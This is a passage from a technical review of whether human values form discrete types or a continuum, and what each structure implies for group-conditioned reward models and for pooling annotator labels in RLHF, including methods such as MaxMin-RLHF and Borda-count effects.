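|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 7% | 12% |
| Social liberalism | 16% | 24% |
| Anti-elite sentiment | 19% | 25% |
| Democratic commitment | 18% | 42% |

Even after the correction, most of the variance on every dimension is within countries. The high figure for democratic commitment may partly reflect differences between countries in how well their governments perform, because that dimension mixes authoritarian values with satisfaction with how democracy is working.

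Country can still be a useful predictor compared with other characteristics. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten language models and calculated how closely each of 50,116 respondents agreed with the models. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social and demographic variables combined, including education, income and religion. Using both explained substantially more than either alone. However, agreement with a language model is a poor measure of a person's values. If the model answers 3, people who answer 2 and 4 get the same score, although they differ from each other more than either differs from the model.

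A small share between countries doesn't rule out discrete groups either, because the same groups might exist in every country.

### Five types of European

In *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans* (2014), Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt looked for such groups with latent class analysis. They used the 21 portraits to classify 155,467 respondents to the European Social Survey from 2008, 2010 and 2012, and found the same five classes each time.

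| Class | Share of Europeans | Values compared with the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 15–16% | Weakest conservation and self-enhancement, fairly strong openness and self-transcendence |
| Strong Social Focus | 17–19% | Strongest conservation and self-transcendence |
| Weak Social Focus | 26–29% | Similar to Strong Social Focus but milder, with the weakest openness |
| Weak Personal Focus | 22–24% | Weakest self-transcendence, fairly strong self-enhancement |
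| Strong Personal Focus | 15–18% | Strongest openness and self-enhancement |

Most countries contained all five classes, in different proportions. The Growth class made up 31–35% of people in Western Europe, 24–30% in the Nordic countries, 10–15% around the Mediterranean and 6–7% in post-Communist countries. It was close to zero in six countries, including Russia and Turkey. The other classes varied less. Weak Social Focus, for instance, ranged from 22–24% in the Nordic countries to 29–33% in post-Communist ones. If these classes are real, a model that grouped users by nationality would mix all five types in most countries.

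Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the typology "reflects the natural structure of European societies". Their main evidence is that the classes are stable over time, since the response patterns of matching classes in different years correlated at 0.976 or higher. But a continuum would also produce stable classes. If a researcher cut the same bell curve into five slices every two years, the slices would keep the same sizes and averages as long as the curve kept its shape.

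The method could not have returned a continuum of values, because the researchers only compared models with between one and ten classes and didn't test one in which values vary by degree. The one-class model assumes that everybody has the same values, apart from a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Both AIC and BIC improved with every added class, as one would expect if the classes were approximating continuous variation. In the 2008 data, a sixth class raised the log-likelihood by 6,990, when a rise of less than 600 would have been enough to improve BIC. The researchers settled on five classes because a different test, which compares each model with the one that has one class fewer, showed no significant improvement from a sixth.

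The number of types has also changed with the method. Magun and Rudnev had earlier used K-means to divide Europeans into four clusters. The 2013 paper found six latent classes in 33 countries, and the later version, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2015), found five in 29 countries. In the five-class typology, the strong and weak forms of social focus differ mainly in degree, so by the standard of De Boeck, Wilson and Acton they look more like two regions of a dimension than two categories. Growth is a better candidate for a distinct type because it has its own combination of values and its share varies most from country to country, but its members could also be at one end of a continuum.

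*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes each European as a blend of extreme types, as in a mixed membership model, rather than sorting people into types. It finds that every member state has people who resemble each type, and that differences between countries are much smaller than differences within them. The finding about differences between and within countries therefore doesn't depend on whether the types are discrete.

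### The three clusters of the Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) found three clusters of countries. Visitors to a website made almost 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers estimated nine average preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree, and the researchers called its three main branches the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

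Hierarchical clustering always produces a tree, even from points spread evenly along a line, and the researcher chooses where to cut it into clusters. The method therefore could not have shown that countries vary continuously. The three clusters also can't be read as three kinds of people, because the clustering used only national averages of individuals' decisions. The visitors were volunteers and disproportionately young, educated men, so those averages may not represent their countries well.

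### Spread, peaks and packages of views

Large individual-level datasets can show variation within countries that averages hide. In the study of 141 countries, Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism, but the standard deviation of individuals' positions is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea. Because opinions can be widely spread without forming two distinct groups, Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for two peaks with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak.

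The test didn't work on their data. People who answer only a few questions can receive only a few different scores, so the distribution has spikes that the test can wrongly count as peaks. The researchers replaced each score with a random draw from the range of positions consistent with the person's answers. That removed the spikes but also blurred the distribution, especially in countries where people had answered the fewest questions. The test results with and without the random draws had a correlation of only 0.08 across countries, so the researchers couldn't tell from the test which publics are split into camps, even with 1.14 million respondents. The measurement model also assumes that each person has a position on a continuous scale, so it could not have identified discrete groups.

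The study does offer evidence on whether people's social and economic views are correlated. They would be strongly correlated if a country consisted mainly of two types of people, such as progressives and conservatives, who disagreed about everything. In the median country the correlation was −0.015. It was +0.70 in the United States, +0.46 in Canada and +0.44 in Germany, but −0.47 in Austria, where social conservatives tended to be on the economic left.

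These figures suggest that people in most countries don't divide into two political types across all issues. They could still divide into a larger number of types with different combinations of views, and the American correlation could come from either two camps or a single left–right dimension. The figures also suggest caution in generalising from American annotators, whose opinions may be unusually correlated across issues. Progressive and conservative clusters found among them might not fit annotators in Brazil or Kenya.

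### Response styles that look like values

People use rating scales in different ways, and a latent class model may group them by these habits. In the 2013 European typology, the largest class (38% of respondents) gave ratings that varied little across the 21 portraits, and another class (9%) gave the most extreme ratings. Magun and colleagues acknowledge that both classes probably have distinct response styles, but argue that their answers still contain information about values because members rate some portraits higher than others.

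Subtracting each person's average rating doesn't remove a habit of using the ends of the scale. Suppose two people rank tradition above adventure, but one rates them 6 and 1 and the other 4 and 3. Both average 3.5, so their adjusted scores are +2.5 and −2.5 for the first and +0.5 and −0.5 for the second. A latent class model could easily put them in different classes although they have the same priorities. The 2014 typology included a term for each person's general level of ratings, but this doesn't remove the habit either. Some of the contrast between its strong and weak classes may therefore be a difference in rating style.

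Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles as an explanation for the consensus they found across countries, but they analyzed how much people agree, not whether people form types. Among annotators, response styles affect slider ratings like those in PRISM much more than choices between two responses.

### Questions that mean different things

A question can also mean different things in different countries. In the United States, people who place themselves on the political right tend to be socially conservative (correlation 0.51). In Slovakia the correlation is −0.20, and Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the reversal in post-Communist countries to the association of "left" with the former regime. A latent class model fitted to both countries together might find two types of social conservative, one on the right and one on the left, even though the countries differ mainly in what "left"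 and "right" mean. Combining the countries could also hide a real pattern, because the positive and negative correlations would partly cancel.

van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, argue that averaging survey items by country makes sense only if the items measure the same concept in every country. Researchers call this property measurement invariance. It often fails for the WVS, whose value dimensions one study judged comparable only among advanced post-industrial democracies. According to Wightman and colleagues, the evidence is better for the version of Schwartz's questionnaire in the European Social Survey.

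Ibrahim and colleagues checked their scales by fitting them separately in five world regions and comparing how strongly each question reflected the underlying attitude. The median correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment but only 0.28 for social liberalism. The comparison of Israel with South Korea uses the social liberalism scale, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The estimate that most variance lies within countries is more reliable, since it also holds for anti-elite sentiment.

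Surveys of the same population can give different results. Respondents to Iceland's national election study scored 0.78 standard deviations more conservative than Icelanders in the European Social Survey. Without a correction for this gap, Iceland's public would have appeared the most divided in the world. Ibrahim and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because the surveys used different questions. A developer who merges labels from several annotation projects, each with its own instructions and requests, could similarly find convincing groups that only reflect which project each annotator worked on.

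## What each structure implies for group-conditioned reward models

A group-conditioned reward model scores the same response differently depending on the user's group. Developers can form groups from what users declare about themselves, such as age or nationality, or infer latent classes from users' labels. They can also skip groups and give each user a vector of weights on a few shared basis rewards. The best choice depends on how people's tastes are distributed, how many labels each user provides, and how many chatbots the developer can test.

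### What declared demographics can add

If a developer knows only a user's group, the best prediction of how much the user values some quality of a response, such as length, is the group's average. The mean squared error of that prediction is the variance within the group. Knowing the group can therefore reduce the error by at most the share of total variance that lies between groups, however much data the developer has. If the groups are countries, the World Values Survey figures suggest this limit is about 31% for questions about sexuality and 9% for questions about science and technology.

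A few labels from a user can be as informative as the user's demographic group. Suppose w follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 unit on the quality. One label then removes 17% of the variance in w, and two remove 29%, which is more than a demographic group that accounts for 20% would remove. The group is more useful if it predicts many tastes at once, because a label on two responses that differ only in length doesn't reveal a taste for warmth.

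*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added a layer for each sociodemographic group to a model that predicted individual annotators' toxicity labels. The model did not perform significantly better with the real groups than with randomly assigned ones. Orlikowski and colleagues later found similar results on five tasks.

### The cost of cutting a continuum into groups

Inferred classes can do better than demographic groups because the algorithm can draw the borders that best fit people's tastes. Almost no variance remains within the classes if they are real, but some always remains if tastes vary continuously.

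Suppose users' ideal response lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and each group gets responses of one length. The best split into two groups is at 300 words. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations above the mean, so the groups should get responses of 220 and 380 words. The variance between the groups is 2/π, or 64%, of the total, and the other 36% remains within the groups. With more groups, each group's best response length is still the average of its users' ideal lengths, and the best borders lie halfway between neighbouring groups' response lengths.

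| Groups | Borders (words) | Lengths provided (words) | Variance left inside groups | Users worse off than if everyone got 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 300 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 300 | 220, 380 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 239, 361 | 178, 300, 422 | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 202, 300, 398 | 149, 255, 345, 451 | 12% | 18% |

In an ideal-point model such as PAL, a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, so the fourth column also shows how much of the average loss remains. The average does not show that, with two groups, users near the border are worse off than they would be with no groups. A user who wants 299 words gets 220, and one who wants 301 gets 380.

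If the developer divides each quality separately, reducing the unexplained variance to 12% takes four groups for one quality, 16 for two and 4,096 for six, assuming the qualities are independent and equally variable. Other ways of dividing the space can reduce the number, but information theory sets a minimum of about 600 groups for six qualities. Using only four groups for all six would leave at least 63% of the variance unexplained. The developer needs fewer groups if tastes are correlated or one quality accounts for most of the variation.

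*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) makes the strict latent class assumption and treats the number of clusters as unknown. If people's preferences vary continuously, no two people have identical preferences, so the correct number of clusters would be the number of users.

### Placing a new user

A personal vector avoids borders between groups, but the developer has to estimate it from the user's labels. To compare the two approaches, suppose again that each pair tests one quality and that weights have a standard deviation of 1. A two-group model can assign new users to a group by the majority of their labels and predict the average weight of everyone with the same majority. A personal model can use the exact count of labels each way and predict the average weight that people with that count would have if weights followed a bell curve. The table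 shows how much of the variance in weights each model leaves unexplained, both when weights follow a bell curve and when people form two equal camps with weights of +1 and −1.

| Labels from the new user | Bell curve, two groups | Bell curve, personal weight | Two camps, two groups | Two camps, personal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| 15 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 22% |
| 51 | 41% | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |

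If annotators vary continuously, a model that gives each annotator a personal weight does better than a two-group model, even with five labels per person, because the two-group model ignores the size of the majority among a person's labels. If annotators form discrete groups, the size of that majority is mostly due to chance, and the two-group model does better with 15 labels per person.

The personal weight does well with few labels only because its estimate starts from the population's distribution. On the bell curve, 19% of users would give five identical answers, and the weight that best fits those answers alone is infinite. Groups work better than a personal weight fitted only to the user's own answers.

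Describing each user with more dimensions requires more labels per user. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that when a personal vector of k weights is estimated from n labels per user, no method can guarantee a loss in reward smaller than a constant times √(k/n). Twice as many dimensions therefore need at least twice as many labels for the same guarantee, and halving the loss takes at least four times as many. Learning the shared basis rewards adds error that shrinks as labels from all users accumulate.

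Park and colleagues also analysed clusters. More clusters bring each user closer to their cluster's average but leave more reward models to estimate. The guarantee for clusters improves more slowly with n than the one for personal vectors, so the theory doesn't show that clusters need fewer labels. But the guarantee for personal vectors assumes that users differ in all k directions, which would be false with two latent classes and six basis rewards.

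Researchers assume very different numbers of labels per user. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), each new user in the TL;DR data provides 50 pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a language model read a few of the user's past choices. Its accuracy on one dataset was 60% with one past choice, 65% with two, and 73% with three or four. Adding 50 user prototypes to this history raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 67.5%, and more prototypes didn't help further. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a small number of labels by using the reward model to predict each user's labels for extra responses and keeping only the confident predictions.

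### Users unlike anyone in the training data

A fixed set of group reward models may have none that suits a new kind of user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a network that uses several pairs a user has labelled to predict that user's choice on a new pair, without retraining.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple network of this type stays biased for some users, however many labels it receives. The network averages a user's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to estimate the user's weights, but the average choice isn't proportional to the weights. If the responses differ by 1 unit, a user with a weight of 1 has an average choice of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a user with a weight of 3 has an average of 0.91. A linear rule that is correct for the first user would give the second a weight of 1.96. They attribute the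 bias to the binary labels, but enough varied labels determine a user's weights, so a network that applied a suitable nonlinear rule could avoid the bias.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, because people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap. In an experiment with 42 people choosing between foods, using response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for participants unlike those in training, with 16 labels per participant. This may be less useful for chatbots, because the time an annotator takes to compare two long responses depends heavily on reading speed.

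### MaxMin-RLHF

A developer may have reward models for several groups but want to train only one chatbot. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training it for whichever group is worst off:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives that person's labels the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on its members' labels, and return to step 2 until the assignments settle.
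4. Calculate the chatbot's average reward according to each group's model.
5. Train the chatbot briefly to raise the lowest average, and return to step 4.

Unlike EM-DPO, this method puts each person entirely in one group. The objective is

max_π min_u E_π[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_0)

where π is the chatbot, r_u is the reward function of group u, and the last term penalises departures from the original model π_0.

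Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that a single reward model can't represent diverse groups. Suppose 20% of annotators choose response A 90% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 30% of the time. A model fitted to everyone's labels predicts 42%, which is 48 percentage points off for the minority and 12 for the majority. Their reward-mismatch lemma converts such errors into a minimum distance between the parameters of the single reward model, φ*, and those of group u's own model, φ_u:

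‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here η_u is group u's share of the population, and D is an upper limit on the size of the responses' features. ε is the difference between u's choices and those of another group, j, minus the largest difference between j and any group other than u. The lemma requires ε to be positive, so u must differ from j more than any other group does.

This condition suits a distinct minority but not a continuum. If the groups are slices of a scale, one end slice always differs from j at least as much as a middle slice does, so the lemma doesn't apply to the middle. For an end slice, ε approaches zero as the slices get narrower. A single reward model still fits people at the ends of the scale badly, but the lemma no longer shows this.

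Both experiments used simulated annotators in two groups. In the first, 80% wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy test because the majority had no preference about length and the minority had none about sentiment.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with contrasting tastes. The clustering put every annotator in the correct group after four rounds, though the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's.

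The researchers then compared the trained chatbots with the original model, using GPT-4 as the judge. On one of three datasets, MaxMin-RLHF won 58% of comparisons by one group's standards and 56% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data won 56% and 45%. But the clustering experiments used equal numbers from each group, so a fairer comparison is with a chatbot trained with a single reward model on balanced data. Averaged over both groups, MaxMin-RLHF led that chatbot by 1 to 5 percentage points on the three datasets. With 50 test requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

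### Minimising regret instead

Because labels determine only the gaps between rewards, adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well, yet could stop MaxMin-RLHF from treating that group as the worst off. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by using regret, the reward a group loses by not having its own best chatbot, π_k:

R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r_k] − E_π[r_k]

Any constant added to r_k cancels out, but differences in scale remain. A group whose members choose more consistently has larger reward gaps, so it can have more regret for the same mismatch.

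Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the groups that EM-DPO found. It trains one chatbot on everyone's labels, giving most weight to annotators who probably belong to heavily weighted groups. It then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's regret, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and repeats.

In the simulation of four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a chatbot trained on all labels equally. In the personality simulation, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14. The second result is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated regret for four fitted groups, but there were only three personalities. Lower regret for the worst-off fitted group doesn't guarantee that the worst-off personality was better served.

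### Moving a border moves the policy

If people vary continuously, where the developer divides them into groups determines which group is worst off, and therefore how the chatbot behaves. Suppose users' ideal response lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words, a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, and the chatbot gives everyone responses of the same length. The table shows the length it would learn for different cutoffs between two groups of users.

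| Border | Average ideal in each group | Length under MaxMin-RLHF | Length under min-max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 150 and 350 | 267 | 250 |
| 300 words | 200 and 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 words | 250 and 450 | 333 | 350 |

Users have the same tastes in every row, but which group is worst off depends on the border. If everyone gets 300 words, the group that prefers short answers is worst off when the border is at 200 words, and the group that prefers long answers is worst off when it is at 400. Regret is more sensitive to the border here because it subtracts the loss a group would still have at its own best length. Only the distance to the group's average remains, so the best compromise is the midpoint of the two averages.

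If the users formed two separate camps, any border drawn in the gap between them would produce the same groups and the same chatbot. A developer could check for separate camps by moving the borders slightly and seeing whether the chatbot's behaviour changes.

Making the groups smaller doesn't solve the problem. If every user were a separate group, both methods would choose the midpoint between the two most extreme ideals, and a single user who wanted 900 words would raise the length from 300 to 500. With few labels per person, the most extreme estimates are also likely to contain the most error.

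Other objectives give dissatisfied users extra weight without needing groups. Park and colleagues combine individual rewards r_i with the formula

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α × r_i))

This becomes the ordinary average as α approaches zero. As α becomes more negative, the users with the lowest rewards count for more, until only the lowest reward matters. The developer still has to choose α and put everyone's rewards on a common scale.

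### A few policies are easier to test

Groups can be useful even if their borders are arbitrary, because a developer can thoroughly test a few policies (trained chatbots or robot controllers). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* for machines such as powered exoskeletons. Medical exoskeletons in the United States require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be impractical to repeat for every user. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that policies trained for individual users are unreliable when feedback is sparse and noisy.

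The PREC method first learns a general representation of the robot's movements without using any labels. It then groups users by which reward model best explains their "good" and "bad" labels. Each group's model learns mainly from its own members' labels, but it also uses everyone else's at a weight of 0.05, which keeps small groups from overfitting. Finally, it trains one policy per group. The company deploying the robots chooses the number of groups, K, for example based on how strict the regulator is, so K is not an estimate of how many kinds of people exist.

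Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots. Each of 30 simulated users had a blend of three preferences, such as stable posture and energy efficiency, and gave 50 or 100 labels. With three or five groups, PREC's policies consistently scored higher than both a single policy and individual policies, in both average satisfaction and the satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users. These groups may have had no gaps between them. In a separate clustering test, PREC's silhouette score for two clusters was 0.64, about the same as for points spread evenly along a line and split in half.

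The comparison doesn't show that groups beat every kind of personal vector. The individual models shared no data between users. Another competitor learned a vector for each user, but it used raw measurements instead of PREC's pretrained representation, and replacing that representation lowered PREC's own scores. None of the competitors modeled preferences as a weighted sum of a few basis rewards, which is how the simulated users' preferences were generated.

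Such a weighted sum can also make personal reward models easier to audit. If every basis reward scores a safe response above a harmful one, so does any sum with non-negative weights, such as LoRe's. A developer could therefore check a million users' reward models on a set of safety examples by checking only ten basis rewards. This wouldn't work for models that allow negative weights, and the developer would still have to test the chatbots trained with the personal reward models.

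### Stereotyping within groups

The main ethical objection to group labels is that they can lead a chatbot to treat individuals as typical members of their group. Suppose people fall into two equally large groups, and group membership explains 10% of the variance in how much they like long answers. In the group that likes long answers more, 37% of members still like them less than the average across both groups. Giving everyone in that group longer answers would move away from what more than a third of them want. Training can make this worse. In the sexism study, models trained on disagreements between clusters exaggerated the differences between those clusters.

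The risk is greater if a language model supplies the group's opinions. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. For women's judgements, one estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. In a second dataset, on chatbot safety, the error increased as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. Amin and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse or stereotyped training data. Even an accurate estimate of a group's average doesn't show how much its members differ.

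A developer can reduce stereotyping by starting from the group's average and adjusting the estimate to fit each user's labels. In the earlier bell-curve example, a user's 15 labels left 25% of the variance unexplained. If group membership explained 20% of the variance, starting from the group's average would reduce this only to 24%, so after 15 labels the developer could ignore the user's group with little loss of accuracy. A developer who can offer only a few tested policies can't adjust to each user, but can let users switch to another group's policy.

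## What each structure implies for pooling labels

A developer who doesn't sort users into groups trains one reward model on everyone's labels. Pooling treats the labels as if one person had given them all, and the Bradley–Terry model finds the scores that best explain that imaginary person's choices. This is the right approach if stable differences between annotators are small, because extra labels average out the noise. Otherwise, the scores are a compromise between annotators, and the kind of compromise depends on how their preferences are distributed.

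### Ranking responses by their win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to mixed labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

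At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often has the higher score.

Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate, can fail to pick a response that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, but Borda count picks B, which wins 70% of its comparisons on average because it always beats C. B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last.

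Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. For the poorer minority, that information could decide whether they can afford college. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would give higher scores to answers that leave out the grant.

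### Average reward as the target

Averaging everyone's rewards would give the minority's stronger preferences more weight. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for this target in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Labels determine each person's rewards only up to a constant, so a good target should rank responses the same way whatever constant we add to each person's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, which rules out max-min objectives. Equal weights are the natural choice, since any others would count some people more than others.

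The average also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish strong feelings from easy choices. A reward gap of −3 means only that a person picks the other response 95% of the time, and they may do so for either reason. Shirali and colleagues say that the choice of target is a social and policy question.

### A minority with a strong preference

Pooling can favour the response with the lower average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators have a reward gap of +1 between responses A and B, and the other 30% have a gap of −3. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. But the share of labels for A is

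0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6%

so the pooled model gives A the higher score.

This happens because the logistic function flattens out. The minority already picks B 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change its labels. If its gap were −30 instead of −3, A would still win 51.2% of the labels, although the average gap would be −8.3. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that the loss in average reward has no upper limit.

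The same effect can favour mediocre responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. For two thirds of users, the medium summary's reward is 1 point higher than the short one's, and for the rest it is 3 points lower. The medium summary wins 50.3% of these comparisons and, by symmetry, the same share against the long one. The pooled model therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average reward.

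Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated worst-case distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a constant β sets how consistently people follow them. At β = 5, someone with the largest possible preference follows it 99% of the time. If each annotator gives one label, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 for some population at that β. When β is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. The worst case can be far worse when developers also require the chatbot to stay close to the original language model. Nobody knows how close real annotators come to these worst cases.

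### Responses that divide people

Pooled scores also depend on how much people disagree about each response. If reward gaps follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the pooled gap is approximately

m / √(1 + πs²/8)

which is the correction that variational reward factorisation applies to its predictions. More spread means a smaller pooled gap.

Suppose everyone values response A 1 point above response C. They value response B 1.5 points above C on average, with a standard deviation of 3 across people.

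| Comparison | Average gap | Standard deviation | Share preferring the first response | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 1.0 |
| B with C | 1.5 | 3 | 67% | 0.7 |
| B with A | 0.5 | 3 | 56% | 0.2 |

If the dataset compares A and B only with C, the pooled model ranks A above B, although B has the higher average and direct comparisons would favour it. No single set of scores can match all three percentages, because the first two rows imply that B is 0.3 points below A and the last implies that it is 0.2 above. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the model finds the closest overall match, giving the most weight to the pairs that annotators compare most often.

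The ranking therefore depends on how often the developer draws each response for comparison. B ranks first if A, B and C are drawn equally often, but A ranks first if C makes up more than about 47% of the draws. Collecting more labels won't change this, because the percentages are already exact.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether this matters for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for each answer from the responses of political groups. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. The test probably understates the problem because it left out all differences within the political groups.

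### Symmetry matters more than classes

In every row of the next table, A's average reward is 0.2 lower than B's, so a model that maximised average reward would always choose B.

| Distribution of reward gaps | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone at −0.2 | 45% |
| Two equal camps at +1.8 and −2.2 | 48% |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 | 47% |
| 70% at +1 and 30% at −3 | 53% |
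| Smooth curve that peaks at +2.8 and tails off exponentially below it | 55% |

Pooling gives the right answer for the two equal camps and the wrong one for the smooth curve in the last row, which has no classes. The first three populations are all symmetric around the average, and Aouad and colleagues prove that this is enough for pooling to give the right answer. Gaps that are symmetric around zero cancel out, so the labels split 50–50. Moving everyone towards B then makes each person more likely to choose it, so B wins the majority.

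For a single pair, then, the harm comes from skew. Across several pairs, it can also come from differences in spread, even if every distribution is symmetric. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward if individual deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. That condition fails whenever some responses divide people more than others.

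Classes still matter indirectly, because two classes of unequal size always produce a skewed distribution if they disagree about a pair. A small religious community with firm rules, for example, might look much like the 30% at −3. But a continuous taste can be just as skewed, so ruling out discrete groups does not show that pooling is safe.

### Why anonymous labels can't supply the correction

A developer who knew how much people differed about each pair could correct the pooled scores. Shirali and colleagues start from the approximation

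share preferring A ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) × V

where ḡ is the average reward gap, V is its variance across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. σ″ is negative when ḡ is positive, so disagreement pulls the share down towards 50%.

Anonymous labels give only the left side of this formula, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward can't be determined from anonymous labels, and that no M-estimator can reliably recover V from them. Nearly all reward models are trained with M-estimators, which choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data.

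Two labels from the same person are enough to estimate V. If p is a person's probability of preferring A, the estimate is

V ≈ Var(p) / σ′(ḡ)²

where σ′ is the first derivative, and Var(p) is a quarter of persistent disagreement, τ. Annotators don't even need to label the same pair twice. A network can learn from each person's labels on two different pairs, and then predict how often someone would give the same answer to one pair twice.

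The correction works only when people differ moderately. For a mean gap of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the approximation gives 39% when the true value is 67%.

Shirali and colleagues also found a way to recover the average exactly from unanimous votes, if someone of every type labels every pair. The odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are exp(Σ g), where Σ g is the sum of the voters' reward gaps (A's reward minus B's). If seven people on a panel of ten have a gap of +1 and three have a gap of −3, the sum is −2, so unanimous votes for B are 7.4 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly favours B. But only about one of the panel's votes in 10,000 would be unanimous. With more than three types, any loss function that trains the chatbot directly on such panel votes and finds the right policy must discard every vote that isn't unanimous.

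In a test with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. It also needed far more labels, because the researchers kept drawing them for each pair until all three types agreed. A developer who knows the types can avoid the extra labels by training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores.

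### Majority vote

Majority voting exaggerates small leads. In the example where 52.6% of labels favour A, a panel of five would choose A 55% of the time, and a panel of 101 would choose it 70% of the time. If the goal is the best average reward, this helps when variation is symmetric, because the majority is then always right and the size of its lead no longer matters. In the example with A, B and C, large panels that judged all three pairs would correctly rank B first. When variation is skewed and the majority favours the wrong option, voting makes that option more likely to win.

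Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator has a similar effect without needing several annotators per pair. It scores a reward model only by how many labels its ranking contradicts, so the size of a gap doesn't affect the score. They tested it on simulated personas modelled on real people, without requiring symmetry. The resulting model's ranking differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for a standard reward model.

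*Nash learning from human feedback* also uses head-to-head votes, in this case to find a chatbot that no other would beat on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is as low as any method can guarantee from one label per person. Even that guarantee allows a large loss, so the method can still favour a majority whose preferences are weak.

### Annotator-reliability models

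Some developers give careful annotators more weight. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method from 1979, assumes that every question has a right answer and estimates how often each annotator gives it. In its simplest form, if annotator i is right with probability q_i, their vote has a weight of

log(q_i / (1 − q_i))

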